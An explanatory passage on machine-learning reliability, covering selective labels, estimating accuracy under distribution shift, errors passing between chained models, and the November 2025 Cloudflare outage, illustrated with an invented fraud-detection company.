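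Testing a model only on accepted cases distorts estimates of its accuracy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites lending research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented a model's accuracy for all applicants. Training a model only on accepted cases can be worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which such a model ends up arbitrarily far from the one that complete outcomes would lead to.

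Statistical corrections exist, but they require strong assumptions. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a model's future error when the mix of cases is changing and outcomes are selective. They give each labelled case a weight:

weight = (how common such cases will be ÷ how common they were) × (1 ÷ the chance of seeing the outcome)

If a type of payment is about to become twice as common, and the company learns the outcome of only one in four, each labelled payment of that type counts eight times in the error estimate. In experiments that included intensive-care records, an estimator that weights cases this way tracked the true error better than methods that corrected only for the shift or only for the missing outcomes.

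The correction works under four conditions. First, among cases with the same recorded inputs, whether the company sees the outcome must be unrelated to what the outcome is. Second, concept shift must be absent. Third, the company must have some chance of seeing the outcome for every kind of case. Fourth, every kind of new case must also appear in the old data. Ulichney and Coston note that the first two conditions cannot be tested directly.

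Automatic blocking breaks the third condition. When nobody reviews the payments above the threshold, their outcomes cannot be observed, so there is nothing to weight. Human judgement can break the first condition, because a reviewer may release a payment for a reason that never enters the data, such as how convincing the customer sounded on the phone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers with such private information and, for certain measures of error, can give only a range of possible values.

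Many companies first run a new model in the background, where it scores live payments while the old system still makes the decisions. This trial counts how many payments the new model would block and reveals the outcomes of those the old system allowed. Payments that the old system blocks still have no outcomes. The trial also can't show the effects of the new model's actions. Because the new model doesn't actually block any payments, customers don't retry them, accounts' risk ratings don't rise, and thieves don't change tactics in response.

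### One set of inputs, several error rates

Analysts cannot, in general, estimate a model's accuracy after a shift from the new inputs alone, even though those inputs arrive immediately and in full. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even an analyst who knows everything about the old inputs and outcomes, and everything about the new inputs, can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new data only if a further assumption fixes P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs. No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift.

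A small example shows why. Out of every 1,000 orders for expensive phones, 200 are fraudulent, and thieves always choose express delivery. A quarter of the 800 honest customers choose it too. A simple model blocks all 400 express orders. It stops every fraud and wrongly blocks 200 honest orders, an error rate of 20%. The next month, 550 out of every 1,000 orders are express. At least three explanations fit:

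| What happened | Fraudulent orders | Honest orders blocked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the old data) | 200 | 200 | 20% |
| More thieves arrived, and everyone behaves as before (label shift) | 400 | 150 | 15% |
| Express orders became more common, and half are still fraudulent (covariate shift) | 275 | 275 | 27.5% |
| Free express delivery attracted honest customers only (concept shift) | 200 | 350 | 35% |

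The model receives the same inputs and blocks the same 550 orders in all three new cases. An analyst who knows which explanation is right can easily calculate how many of those blocks are wrongful. Under covariate shift, express orders are 1.375 times as common as before, so wrongful blocks rise from 200 to 275. Under label shift, there are three quarters as many honest customers, so wrongful blocks fall from 200 to 150. An estimator that uses only the old data and the new inputs must give the same answer in all three cases, so it can be right for at most one of these explanations.

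A shift can occur without any change in the inputs. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) points out that if the old and new inputs have identical distributions, an estimate based on them should show no change in performance. But the outcomes could have changed in any way, so the estimate could be badly wrong.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

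Despite the proof, estimators can still work well on particular kinds of shift. Garg and colleagues proposed one called Average Thresholded Confidence. Suppose a model is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 labelled cases held out from before the shift. The analyst finds the confidence level that exactly 1,000 of those cases fall below, say 70%, then runs the model on 10,000 unlabelled cases from after the shift. If 1,800 of them have a confidence below 70%, the estimated error rate is 18%.

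The method requires only that the number of cases below 70% keeps matching the number of errors, even if they aren't the same cases. Averaging the model's confidence requires more, because it works only if the model stays calibrated. When photographs came from new collections similar to the original one, Garg and colleagues' estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Estimates from averaging the confidence were off by about 6 points, even after calibration on the old data.

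The accuracy estimates were much worse when the new data contained unfamiliar subgroups. In one test on animal photographs, the average error was 4.2 points when the new data contained the same subgroups as the training data, and 11.4 points when it contained different ones. A similar problem arises for the fraud model when the company starts serving a new type of merchant. Garg and colleagues also describe a theoretical case in which the method overestimates accuracy when the most informative input covers a narrower range after the shift.

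Accuracy is also a poor measure for fraud detection. Only 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, so a model that approved every payment would be 99.9% accurate. If the invented model misses half of all fraud, it makes 5,495 errors per million payments: 4,995 wrongful blocks costing £5 each and 500 missed frauds costing £95 each. A single error rate combines the two types, so it can't show which is growing.

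Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, address this weakness by adjusting the model's confidence separately for each class. Their tool can then estimate measures such as the share of positive cases the model catches. They evaluated it in 6,572 settings and report 43% less estimation error than earlier methods in real-world classification tasks. The tests used images, and the shifts came mainly from changes in how people captured them. The tool also learns its adjustments from old labelled data, so it would not detect that a £30 grocery payment had become riskier.

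### Reproducing the shift on old data

A model's inputs can change because customers changed or because the software that records the inputs broke. Suppose the fraud model suddenly receives many payments from cards with no purchase history. The company may have attracted new customers, or a program may have failed to find the history and filled in zeros. Leest and colleagues showed how much this distinction matters by simulating both kinds of change for a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. In one simulation subscribers listened less, and in the other half the listening records wrongly became zeros.

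One study compared two estimators of the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of departures the model catches. The first estimator assumes that the customers changed. Its average error was 0.01 when they had, but 0.16 when the records had changed instead. In that second case, assuming no change in performance gave a smaller error of 0.09. The second estimator assumes that only the records changed. Its average error was 0.05 when that was true and 0.41 when it wasn't.

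Their own method, counterfactual model testing, recreates both changes on old data with known outcomes. Engineers first identify what has gone wrong in the software, for example that half of all lookups in a customer table are failing, and damage the old records in the same way. Next they reweight the old customers to resemble the current ones, using only information the fault has not touched. Finally they run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. To estimate the value of a repair, they repeat the test with one fault undone.

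The main experiments used twelve public datasets, plus data on music subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. The shifts in customers were real, but Leest and colleagues simulated the software faults so that they could measure each fault's true effect. The faults included missing fields, failed lookups, out-of-date records and changed codes. With missing data in the subscription case, the method's estimate of the F1 score was off by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.2 points when assuming no change and 9.9 when reweighting the customers alone. The new method was usually the most accurate, but assuming no change did slightly better for the loan model's F1 score under missing data.

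These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew which faults they had introduced. In another experiment with four faults at once, the estimates worsened as more of them went unidentified. The method also can't recreate a change in outcomes among customers who look the same in the data used for reweighting. In a simulated twelve-week run of the subscription model, where outcomes took 37 days to arrive, it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall occurred even without simulated faults, and the rate at which subscribers left nearly doubled at the same time. Its cause is unknown, but a concept shift would produce this kind of failure.

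The tests were better at comparing repairs. In week 6, lookups were failing for many subscribers, but fixing them would have improved the model very little. Correcting a changed payment code would have helped much more. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening records would have lowered the F1 score. An engineer who repaired the most visible fault first could have wasted time or made the predictions worse.

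### What partial assurance costs

A company can still gather evidence about its model. The most direct way to deal with selective labels is a randomised holdout, in which the company lets through a small random share of the payments that the model would block and waits to see which are fraudulent.

Suppose the invented company lets through 1% of its 5,495 daily blocks. That is about 55 payments, 50 legitimate and 5 fraudulent. The frauds cost £475 and the avoided wrongful blocks save £250, so the holdout costs about £225 a day. After a month the company has about 1,650 such payments. Once their outcomes arrive, it can estimate the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent to within about 1.4 percentage points. But the outcomes arrive late, so the estimate covers only past payments.

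If the company randomly selects individual payments for the holdout, a thief who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Making the random choice once per card avoids this. The company may also be unwilling to release a £5,000 payment that looks fraudulent, but then it learns nothing about large payments. It could instead release them less often and give each one more weight. For such choices, *Hidden Tails* (2026) proposes ranking the missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove per unit of cost. A holdout is much more expensive in lending, where one bad loan can cost thousands of pounds.

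A small live trial provides evidence about the effects of a model's decisions. The company could let a new model decide 1% of payments, or 10,000 a day, and expect about 50 wrongful blocks a day. If the model's scores were half a standard deviation too high, there would be about 190, and the rise in total blocks would be obvious within a day. The company would also see whether blocked customers retry or complain.

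A small trial harms some real customers, and it can miss problems that appear only at full scale. Reviewers can handle 190 extra cases but not 19,000, and thieves may not bother to adapt to a model that decides one payment in a hundred. A trial in June also provides little evidence about how the model will behave in December. Expanding the trial in stages is itself a safeguard, but each stage tests the model only under the conditions at the time.

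A modest number of new labels can sometimes repair the scores. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) found that none of the medical models it tested was protected from a change in how common the outcome was, but that recalibrating them on 500 local patients largely removed the problem. Fraud is much rarer than most outcomes doctors predict, so a random sample of 500 payments would probably contain none. The company would need a far larger sample or one that concentrated on payments with high scores.

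The easiest option is to state an assumption about the shift and calculate what follows from it. The assumption can be less restrictive than pure label shift or covariate shift. Chen and colleagues allow the outcomes and a few inputs to change together, as when more customers leave in some American states and fewer in others, while everything else about the customers stays the same. On real shifts, their method reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. But the assumption may be false, and it may be impossible to tell from the unlabelled data.

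A company can also work with several assumptions at once. In the phone example, the error rate is between 15% and 35% under the three explanations, but at least 36% of express orders are fraudulent under each of them. That is far above the company's 5% threshold, so it should keep blocking express orders whichever of the three is true. Blocking them would be wrong only under an explanation the company had not considered, such as thieves switching to standard delivery while honest customers moved to express.

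## How errors pass from one model to the next

A fraud model's inputs often come from other models. In the invented company, one model estimates how risky each merchant is, and another estimates whether a device belongs to the cardholder. The fraud model uses both estimates. Its score helps set the account's risk rating, which the lending model uses to set credit limits. When engineers replace or retrain one of these models, the models that depend on it receive different data, even if customers and thieves behave as before.

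### A system of models as a graph

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) represents such a system as a directed graph, in which each point is a model and each arrow runs from a model to another that uses its output. In the company's graph, arrows run from the merchant and device models to the fraud model, then to the account rating, then to the lending model. Wu and colleagues assume that the graph has no loops. The company's graph has one, because the fraud model also uses the account rating, but the rest of it fits their description.

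Any change to an upstream model is a distribution shift for everything downstream, even when the test data is fixed. If engineers test the fraud model on the same payments every month and the merchant model changes between tests, the fraud model receives different merchant scores for the same payments. This is often concept shift, because a merchant score of 2% may now correspond to a different rate of fraud.

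Training all the models together would avoid some of these problems, but Wu and colleagues list several reasons why companies often can't. An outside supplier may own one of the models. Some models need retraining every few hours and others far less often. A widely used model may feed hundreds of others with conflicting requirements. Common types of model, such as decision trees, don't work with the usual method of joint training.

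An average score can hide the effect of an update on the models downstream. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* points out that an update meant to improve a model can add new errors, for example when a cloud image-recognition service changes and the software that calls it stops working correctly. Suppose the old merchant model misjudges 50 merchants in 1,000 and the new one misjudges 40, but 25 of those 40 are merchants the old model got right. The new model is more accurate, yet the fraud model now receives wrong scores for 25 merchants whose scores used to be correct.

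Practitioners interviewed for *Model Compression in Practice* (2023) explained that small errors can also add up along a chain of models. If each of five models is right 98% of the time, their errors are independent, and any one error makes the final result wrong, the chain is right only about 90% of the time.

### Why a better model can make the next one worse

Wu and colleagues use the term "self-defeating improvement" for an update that makes a model better at its own task but makes a downstream model worse, even after engineers retrain the downstream model. To explain how this can happen, they split the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts:

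L − L\* = (L_v − L\*) + (L_H − L_v) + (L − L_H)

L is the downstream model's average loss, a measure of its errors. L\* is the lowest loss any system could achieve. L_v is the lowest loss achievable with the outputs of the current upstream model, v. L_H is the lowest loss achievable with those outputs and the type of downstream model the engineers have chosen.

The first part, L_v − L\*, is the upstream error. It grows when an update removes information that the downstream model needs. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs the same way, which would leave a downstream model unable to identify breeds. Similarly, a merchant model might get better at separating real shops from fake ones by giving all real shops nearly the same score. The fraud model could then no longer use that score to tell a jeweller from a grocer.

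The second part, L_H − L_v, is the downstream approximation error. In one of Wu and colleagues' illustrations, an upstream model places each case at a point on a plane, and the downstream model separates two classes with a straight line. A better upstream model puts the points closer to their true positions, but the true boundary between the classes is curved, so these points are harder to separate with a straight line than the old, less accurate ones.

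The third part, L − L_H, is the downstream estimation error, which comes from limited data. In another illustration, the downstream model can fit the curve it needs but has only six labelled examples. After the upstream model improves, the best curve is more complicated, and six examples are too few to find it. More data would help here, and a more flexible model would help in the straight-line illustration, but neither would restore information that the upstream model has discarded.

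When a model has two upstream models, part of the upstream error may be a compatibility error, meaning that one upstream model is not the best match for the other. Suppose the fraud model estimates a customer's total spending by adding one model's estimate of online spending to another's estimate of spending in shops. Both upstream models sometimes mistake an online payment for one made in a shop. When they do this with a £40 payment, the online figure is £40 too low and the shop figure is £40 too high, so the total is right. If engineers then fix only the online model, both models count the payment and the total is £40 too high. Retraining the fraud model can correct the average error, but it can't identify which customers' totals are wrong.

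An update can also make two models too similar. Suppose that out of 100 frauds, the device model flags 60 and an address model flags 70, including 40 that both flag. Together they flag 90. An updated device model flags 70, but they are the same 70 that the address model flags. The device model has improved, but together the two now flag 20 fewer frauds. Wu and colleagues suggest that this could happen in advertising, where one model predicts clicks and another predicts purchases. Nobody can buy through an advert without clicking on it, so the two models' predictions may be correlated.

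Most updates are probably not self-defeating improvements, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that better upstream models often help the models downstream. However, *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), which proposes a way to choose a model for each part of a larger system, assumes in its theoretical analysis that a better model in one part never harms the others.

### The car and pedestrian experiment

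Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a system that a self-driving car might use. The system receives two pictures from cameras mounted side by side. One model estimates the disparity of each point, which is how far the point shifts between the pictures. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so the system can turn disparities into a three-dimensional map. Separate models then use the map and the pictures to find cars and pedestrians.

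The researchers trained the old version of the disparity model to minimise errors in distance and the new version to minimise errors in disparity. On the disparity test, the new version reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. The researchers then retrained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each version's output. The table gives the detectors' average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

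| Task and detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained only on nearby pedestrians | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained only on nearby pedestrians | 44.10 | 46.14 |

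The new disparity model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where its average error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2. Most cars are fairly far away, so the improvement did not help with most of the cars the detectors had to find. Wu and colleagues attribute the detectors' drop in performance to upstream error. The drop was only about one point, so chance variation in training might explain some of it.

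The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was more accurate, yet one detector's score fell by almost seven points. The other's score hardly changed in three dimensions but fell by about two points when measured on a view from above. The detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the new model's maps of distant people were noisier. When the researchers removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the new disparity model gave better results with both detectors. Its maps had contained useful information that the detectors had failed to learn from. However, the change only brought Point-RCNN back to about its original score.

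*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) later found a similar problem in individual decisions. It replaced the object detector in a driving system and examined the moments when this affected braking. Across ten pairs of detectors, the replacement made 37% to 52% of those moments worse. Even upgrades that found noticeably more objects made about two in five of them worse, and helped overall mainly because the good changes were larger than the bad ones. This is weaker evidence of a self-defeating improvement than Wu and colleagues' results, because a system can get better overall while many of its decisions get worse. For a business, though, the worse decisions may affect customers who had no problem before the upgrade.

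After an upstream model is updated, engineers can retrain the downstream models from scratch or adjust the existing ones. For self-driving systems, *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) compares both options with adding a small "stitching" layer that translates the new model's output for the unchanged downstream models. In the hardest case tested, the perception model was trained on a different dataset from the downstream models.

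Wu and colleagues also asked whether making an upstream model fairer could make the models downstream less fair. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) partly answers this for the case where one developer adapts another's model. It shows mathematically that the adapted model may not inherit a constraint built into the original, and can even reverse it. The constraint still limits what the second developer can achieve.

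### Entanglement, undeclared consumers and stacked corrections

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google describe three patterns that make such problems more likely. The first is entanglement, which they sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model combines its inputs so that changing one can alter the effect of all the others.

Correcting an error can therefore do harm. Suppose the company buys its merchant scores from a supplier, and the scores are half what they should be. Merchants with a score of 2% have a fraud rate of 4%, and the fraud model has learned to treat a 2% score as a 4% risk. The supplier then corrects the mistake without telling anyone. The same merchants now score 4%, which the fraud model treats as an 8% risk. Even if this raises the fraud model's scores for legitimate payments by only a tenth of a standard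 deviation, the staff can no longer review every block.

The company could retrain the fraud model, but its records of past payments contain the old merchant scores. Unless the supplier can recalculate those, the company must wait for confirmed outcomes on payments with the new scores. Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed version of an input until engineers have checked its replacement. However, the fixed version becomes out of date, which is a particular drawback when thieves are changing their methods.

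An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. Suppose the fraud model writes every score to a shared log. An engineer on another team builds an account-rating system that reads the log and lowers the rating of any account with a payment that scores above the blocking threshold. The fraud team later installs a new model whose scores for legitimate payments are half a standard deviation higher. The team raises its own threshold to match, so the model still blocks 4,995 legitimate payments a day. But the rating system keeps the old threshold, and about 18,900 legitimate payments a day now lower a customer's rating. The lending model then cuts the credit limits of customers who have done nothing unusual, while the fraud team's figures still look normal.

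Companies can prevent this by restricting access to the scores, so that any team wanting to use them has to ask. They can also keep a record of which systems use which data. Sculley and colleagues note that software tools can trace dependencies in code, but that similar tools for data are much less common.

These measures are harder to apply when components belong to different organisations. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that each organisation usually sees and controls only its own part. In their example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. The result is a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress. Neumann and Singh argue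 that auditors should test each component and also examine how they interact, because interactions can strengthen, weaken or cancel out an error.

The third pattern is the correction cascade, in which engineers build a model to correct another model's output, then build further corrections on top. Suppose the company's fraud model scores gift-card payments 2 percentage points too low, and engineers add a small model that raises these scores by 2 points. A payment with a true risk of 4% gets 2% from the first model and 4% from the second. The company allows it because 4% is below the 5% threshold. Another team then builds a correction for business customers that starts from the corrected scores.

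A year later, engineers fix the original fault. The fraud model now gives the gift-card payment the right score, 4%, but the gift-card correction raises it to 6%, and the software blocks the payment. The engineers see more wrongful blocks in their tests and may withdraw the fix. If they keep the fix and remove the gift-card correction, they still have to check the correction for business customers. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock", because improving any one part makes the whole system worse. They suggest giving the original model inputs that distinguish the cases, or training a separate model for the special case. The price increases that Zillow's managers allegedly added in 2021 were a cruder correction of this kind.

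### Data problems that stay hidden for years

Errors can enter a system long before anyone trains a model. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) studied what they call data cascades, in which problems with data compound and cause harm later in a project. Between May and July 2020, the researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 people who worked on AI. Of these, 23 were based in or worked mainly on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. Most worked in areas such as health, farming and the environment, and seven worked in credit and finance.

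Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The most common type, which 54.7% reported, arose when a model trained on clean data was used in messier conditions. For example, wind or rain could move a traffic camera slightly and make a model miss violations. In addition, 43.4% described cascades that began when developers made decisions about data in a field they didn't know well. Conflicting incentives between developers and data collectors affected 32.1%, and poor documentation affected 20.8%.

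Cascades of the first type took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after the model was in use. Developers had few direct measures of data quality, so they relied on the accuracy of the whole system, which gave little indication of where a problem had started. Sambasivan and colleagues concluded that earlier checks could often have prevented the damage.

The 92% figure does not show how common these failures are in business, because the researchers recruited participants through professional networks and personal contacts, focused on difficult, high-stakes projects, and relied on participants' own accounts. Their definition covers wasted work and abandoned projects as well as wrong decisions. The delay is probably more relevant to the fraud model. If a data error can go unnoticed for two years, the company may retrain its model on the faulty data many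 times before anyone finds the error.

More recent interviews suggest that responsibility for the whole chain is still a problem. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, more than half of them in the car industry and other safety-critical work. Different teams owned the data sources, the models and the checks, but nobody owned the connections between them. A fault could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

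One engineer's team used a model to check the labels in its own training data. When the model's answer differed sharply from a label, the team treated the label as suspect. The check found mistakes on a scale that people could not have matched, but the model had trained on labels of the same kind. If those labels consistently contained the same mistake, the model would learn it and not flag it. A fraud model could fail in the same way if its training data recorded every blocked payment as fraud and engineers then used the model to check those records.

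### When errors fade and when they build up

How long an upstream error goes on causing trouble depends on how quickly the system replaces the bad information. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, describe this mathematically. They separate a component's primary errors, which it would make even with perfect inputs, from propagated errors, which faulty inputs cause. The downstream error rate at time t is

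λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tⱼ))

Here λ₀ is the rate of primary errors, and the sum covers every upstream error so far, at times tⱼ. Each upstream error immediately raises the downstream error rate by α, and β sets how fast that increase fades. Over time, each upstream error causes an average of α/β extra downstream errors.

Suppose the merchant model wrongly marks a popular shop as high-risk. Wrongful blocks immediately rise by 30 an hour (α = 30), and the increase halves about every 1.4 hours as newer data replace the bad score (β = 0.5). The mistake causes 60 extra wrongful blocks in all. Six such mistakes a day would add 360, raising the company's total from 5,495 blocks to 5,855, which the staff can still review.

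If the company refreshes merchant scores ten times more slowly (β = 0.05), each increase takes about 14 hours to halve, and new mistakes occur before the effects of old ones have faded. Each mistake now causes 600 extra wrongful blocks. Within a few days, the total settles at about 9,100 blocks a day, although the merchant model makes no more mistakes than before.

Pan and colleagues expect errors to fade in a self-driving car because new camera images constantly replace old ones. Many business systems instead store their outputs. A wrong account rating may stay in a database until someone corrects it, so β is close to zero and one error can affect every later decision about that customer.

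The number of errors that each error causes at the next stage, on average, determines whether errors multiply or die out along a chain. If that number is 0.5, one original error leads to about 0.13 errors three stages later, and if it is two, to eight. Errors can also multiply or die out in chains of language models, depending on whether later steps correct earlier mistakes.

The company usually can't tell whether a particular wrongful block was a primary or a propagated error, but it can use the formula to calculate a probability. The company normally makes about 208 wrongful blocks an hour. Just after a merchant mistake adds 30 an hour, a given wrongful block has about a 13% chance of resulting from that mistake.

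Pan and colleagues tested the approach in a driving simulator. They introduced errors into two object-detection components and used the first 180 seconds of each run to predict how many location errors would occur in the next 20. Their model did much better than simpler ones that ignored propagation when the errors came in bursts, but only about as well when errors were introduced throughout the run, as in steady rain or fog. This fits the idea that recent upstream errors are most informative when their number keeps changing. The researchers have not yet tested the method on data from real vehicles.

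The method is also less suited to distribution shift because it assumes that each component's own error rate stays constant. If a holiday sale makes the merchant model and the fraud model worse at the same time, the method could wrongly attribute the fraud model's added errors to the merchant model. The company might then repair the merchant model and find that the fraud model still blocks too many payments.

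Pan and colleagues also assume that errors travel only forwards, from each stage to the next. The loop through the company's account rating breaks this assumption. If every two wrongful blocks lead to one more on average, the loop doubles the total number of wrongful blocks. If each leads to at least one more on average, the total keeps growing until something else limits it, such as customers no longer using their cards.

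## When a fault in the model's software stops the whole service

A wrong merchant score leaves the fraud model running, but other faults in a model's data crash the software that uses the model. Everything that relies on that software then fails, including services that don't need the model's score.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network between many websites and their visitors. Each page request goes through Cloudflare's proxy, a program that checks the request and passes it on. As part of these checks, a machine-learning model gives the request a bot score. The score runs from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly from a person), according to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*. Website owners can write rules that make the proxy block visitors based on the score, without human review.

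On the day of the outage, Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of how a file brought down much of its network. The company's bot-detection model reads the list of its inputs, called features, from this file. Because the people who run bots change their methods quickly, a program rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to every machine on the network.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing the permissions on the database that supplied the feature list. They wanted each query to run under the account of the user who started it, so that one bad query could not affect other users. The change also let users see the descriptions of some underlying tables in a second database. The program that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database, so it now received a second copy of the columns from the second database and wrote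 the duplicates into the file as extra features.

The model normally used about 60 features, and the proxy saved time by reserving memory for up to 200. The faulty file had more than 200, which is more than three times the usual number, although Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size. The newer version of the proxy could not handle a list over the limit, so it crashed and visitors received an error page.

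The first customers saw errors at 11:28, 23 minutes after the permission change. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) gives a shorter duration for the main failure, about two hours and ten minutes. It is a plan for new safeguards that followed a second, smaller outage on 5 December.

Outside measurements support Cloudflare's account. ThousandEyes (2025), a monitoring service, found that the company's servers were reachable but returned errors when the bot-detection software tried to evaluate a request. A second ThousandEyes report (2025) lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the many services affected.

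### A score of zero

Some of Cloudflare's customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which did not crash. It failed to calculate the bot scores and gave every request a score of zero.

In Cloudflare's documentation, a bot score of zero means "not computed", but zero is also lower than 1, the score for an almost certain bot. Cloudflare's *Custom rules* gives an example rule that blocks login requests scoring below 30, except those from approved bots such as search engines. During the outage, a rule like this would have stopped every ordinary visitor from logging in. Cloudflare confirms that customers with bot-blocking rules would have turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors. Customers whose rules didn't use the score saw no effect.

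Whether a rule blocked visitors therefore depended on its exact wording. The same documentation describes built-in settings that act on a score of 1 and on scores from 2 to 29. Neither setting covers a score of zero, so if they worked the same way in 2025, they would have let the visitors in.

The damage also depends on whether high scores mean high or low risk. Suppose the invented company's fraud software fails for three hours and records a score of zero for all 125,000 payments. The company's scores rise with risk, so its software approves everything. If the model normally catches half of all fraud, about 60 extra frauds get through, at a cost of about £6,000, unless thieves exploit the gap. If low scores meant high risk, as they do at Cloudflare, the software would block all 125,000 payments. The extra wrongful blocks would cost about £620,000, and staff would need three weeks to review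 them.

Nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests that the visitors or the bots had changed. This was a fault in the data pipeline, the chain of programs that prepares a model's inputs, not a distribution shift. But the customers' rules received only the scores, so they responded to the zeros as they would have to a real surge in bot traffic, and no person had to confirm that the surge was real.

The outage also shows a risk of adapting quickly to real shifts. Instacart coped with the stockpiling of 2020 partly by running its predictions every hour, and Cloudflare updated its feature file every five minutes for a similar reason. Frequent updates help only if they reach the live system quickly, which leaves little time to check them. Cloudflare had treated the file as safe because its own software produced it, and has since promised to check such files as strictly as data from customers.

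### Why the cause took two hours to find

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers began to investigate a minute later. They did not focus on restoring an old version of the feature file until 13:37.

One reason is that the fault came and went. Cloudflare was gradually applying the permission change to its database machines. Every five minutes, the program that built the feature file ran its query on some of those machines. If they already had the change, the file was faulty and the network failed; otherwise, the file was good and the network recovered. Faulty files became more common as the change spread. Once all the machines had it, every file was faulty and the errors became constant.

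Staff suspected an attack because the service kept recovering and failing again every few minutes, which a broken program doesn't usually do but an attacker can cause by starting and stopping. They knew of several recent, very large distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a network with traffic to overwhelm it. Then, by coincidence, the status page that Cloudflare uses to tell customers about outages also went down. Cloudflare hosts that page on another company's equipment so that it will stay up if Cloudflare's own network fails, and some staff concluded that an attacker might be targeting both.

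The engineers also tried to fix the wrong system first. They first noticed a high error rate in Workers KV, a data-storage service that many other Cloudflare products use. Workers KV was failing because requests to it went through the proxy, but the team spent more than an hour and a half trying to repair Workers KV itself by redirecting traffic and limiting some accounts.

Other services failed because of similar dependencies. Access, which checks people's identities before they can open a company's internal applications, relied on both the proxy and Workers KV, so most people who tried to log in through it couldn't. Turnstile, a test that distinguishes people from bots, did not load. Cloudflare used Turnstile on the login page of its dashboard, so most customers who weren't already logged in could not reach their settings. A customer whose rules were blocking every visitor may have been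 unable to switch those rules off.

Cloudflare's email filter failed less visibly. It kept processing messages, but identified spam less accurately because it had lost access to a source of information about senders' reputations.

At 13:05, engineers reduced the damage by switching Workers KV and Access to an older version of the proxy. They stopped the program that built the faulty files at 14:24 and sent out a good file at 14:30. As service recovered, customers who had been waiting to log in all tried at once, many repeatedly, and overloaded the dashboard until about 15:30. The tools for diagnosing errors had also slowed the network during the outage, because recording each error took so much processing power.

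### How often the model is the cause

The Cloudflare outage involved the bot-detection model but was not caused by its predictions. Older evidence from Google suggests that such outages are common. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) draws on almost 15 years of experience to review the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. It classifies each outage by whether it was specific to machine learning and by whether it came from the difficulty of coordinating many computers. Most were not specific to machine learning.

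In the talk *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon, another Google engineer, reports that about 30% of the outages were inherent to machine learning and about 40% were inherent to distributed systems, which spread their work over many computers. The two groups can overlap, so between 30% and 60% of the outages belonged to neither. McGlohon lists the usual causes as updates that engineers had not tested properly, overloaded machines, and unexpected interactions between systems. The Cloudflare outage involved a poorly tested update and an unexpected interaction.

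The Google figures describe a single pipeline before 2020 and may not apply to the language models that companies use now. Two more recent studies of such models use Microsoft's internal records. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined services that let customers use, train and adapt generative models. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, looked only at inference, the stage at which a trained model answers requests.

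| | Generative AI services | Inference services |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2020 to February 2024 | April to June 2025 |
| Sample | Hundreds of thousands of incidents, with a closer study of some severe ones | 156 severe incidents |
| Causes of severe incidents | Infrastructure 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' misuse 14.1%, operators' errors 12.7% | Inference engine 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16%, operations 4% |
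| Severe incidents with invalid outputs | 14.5% | About 3% |
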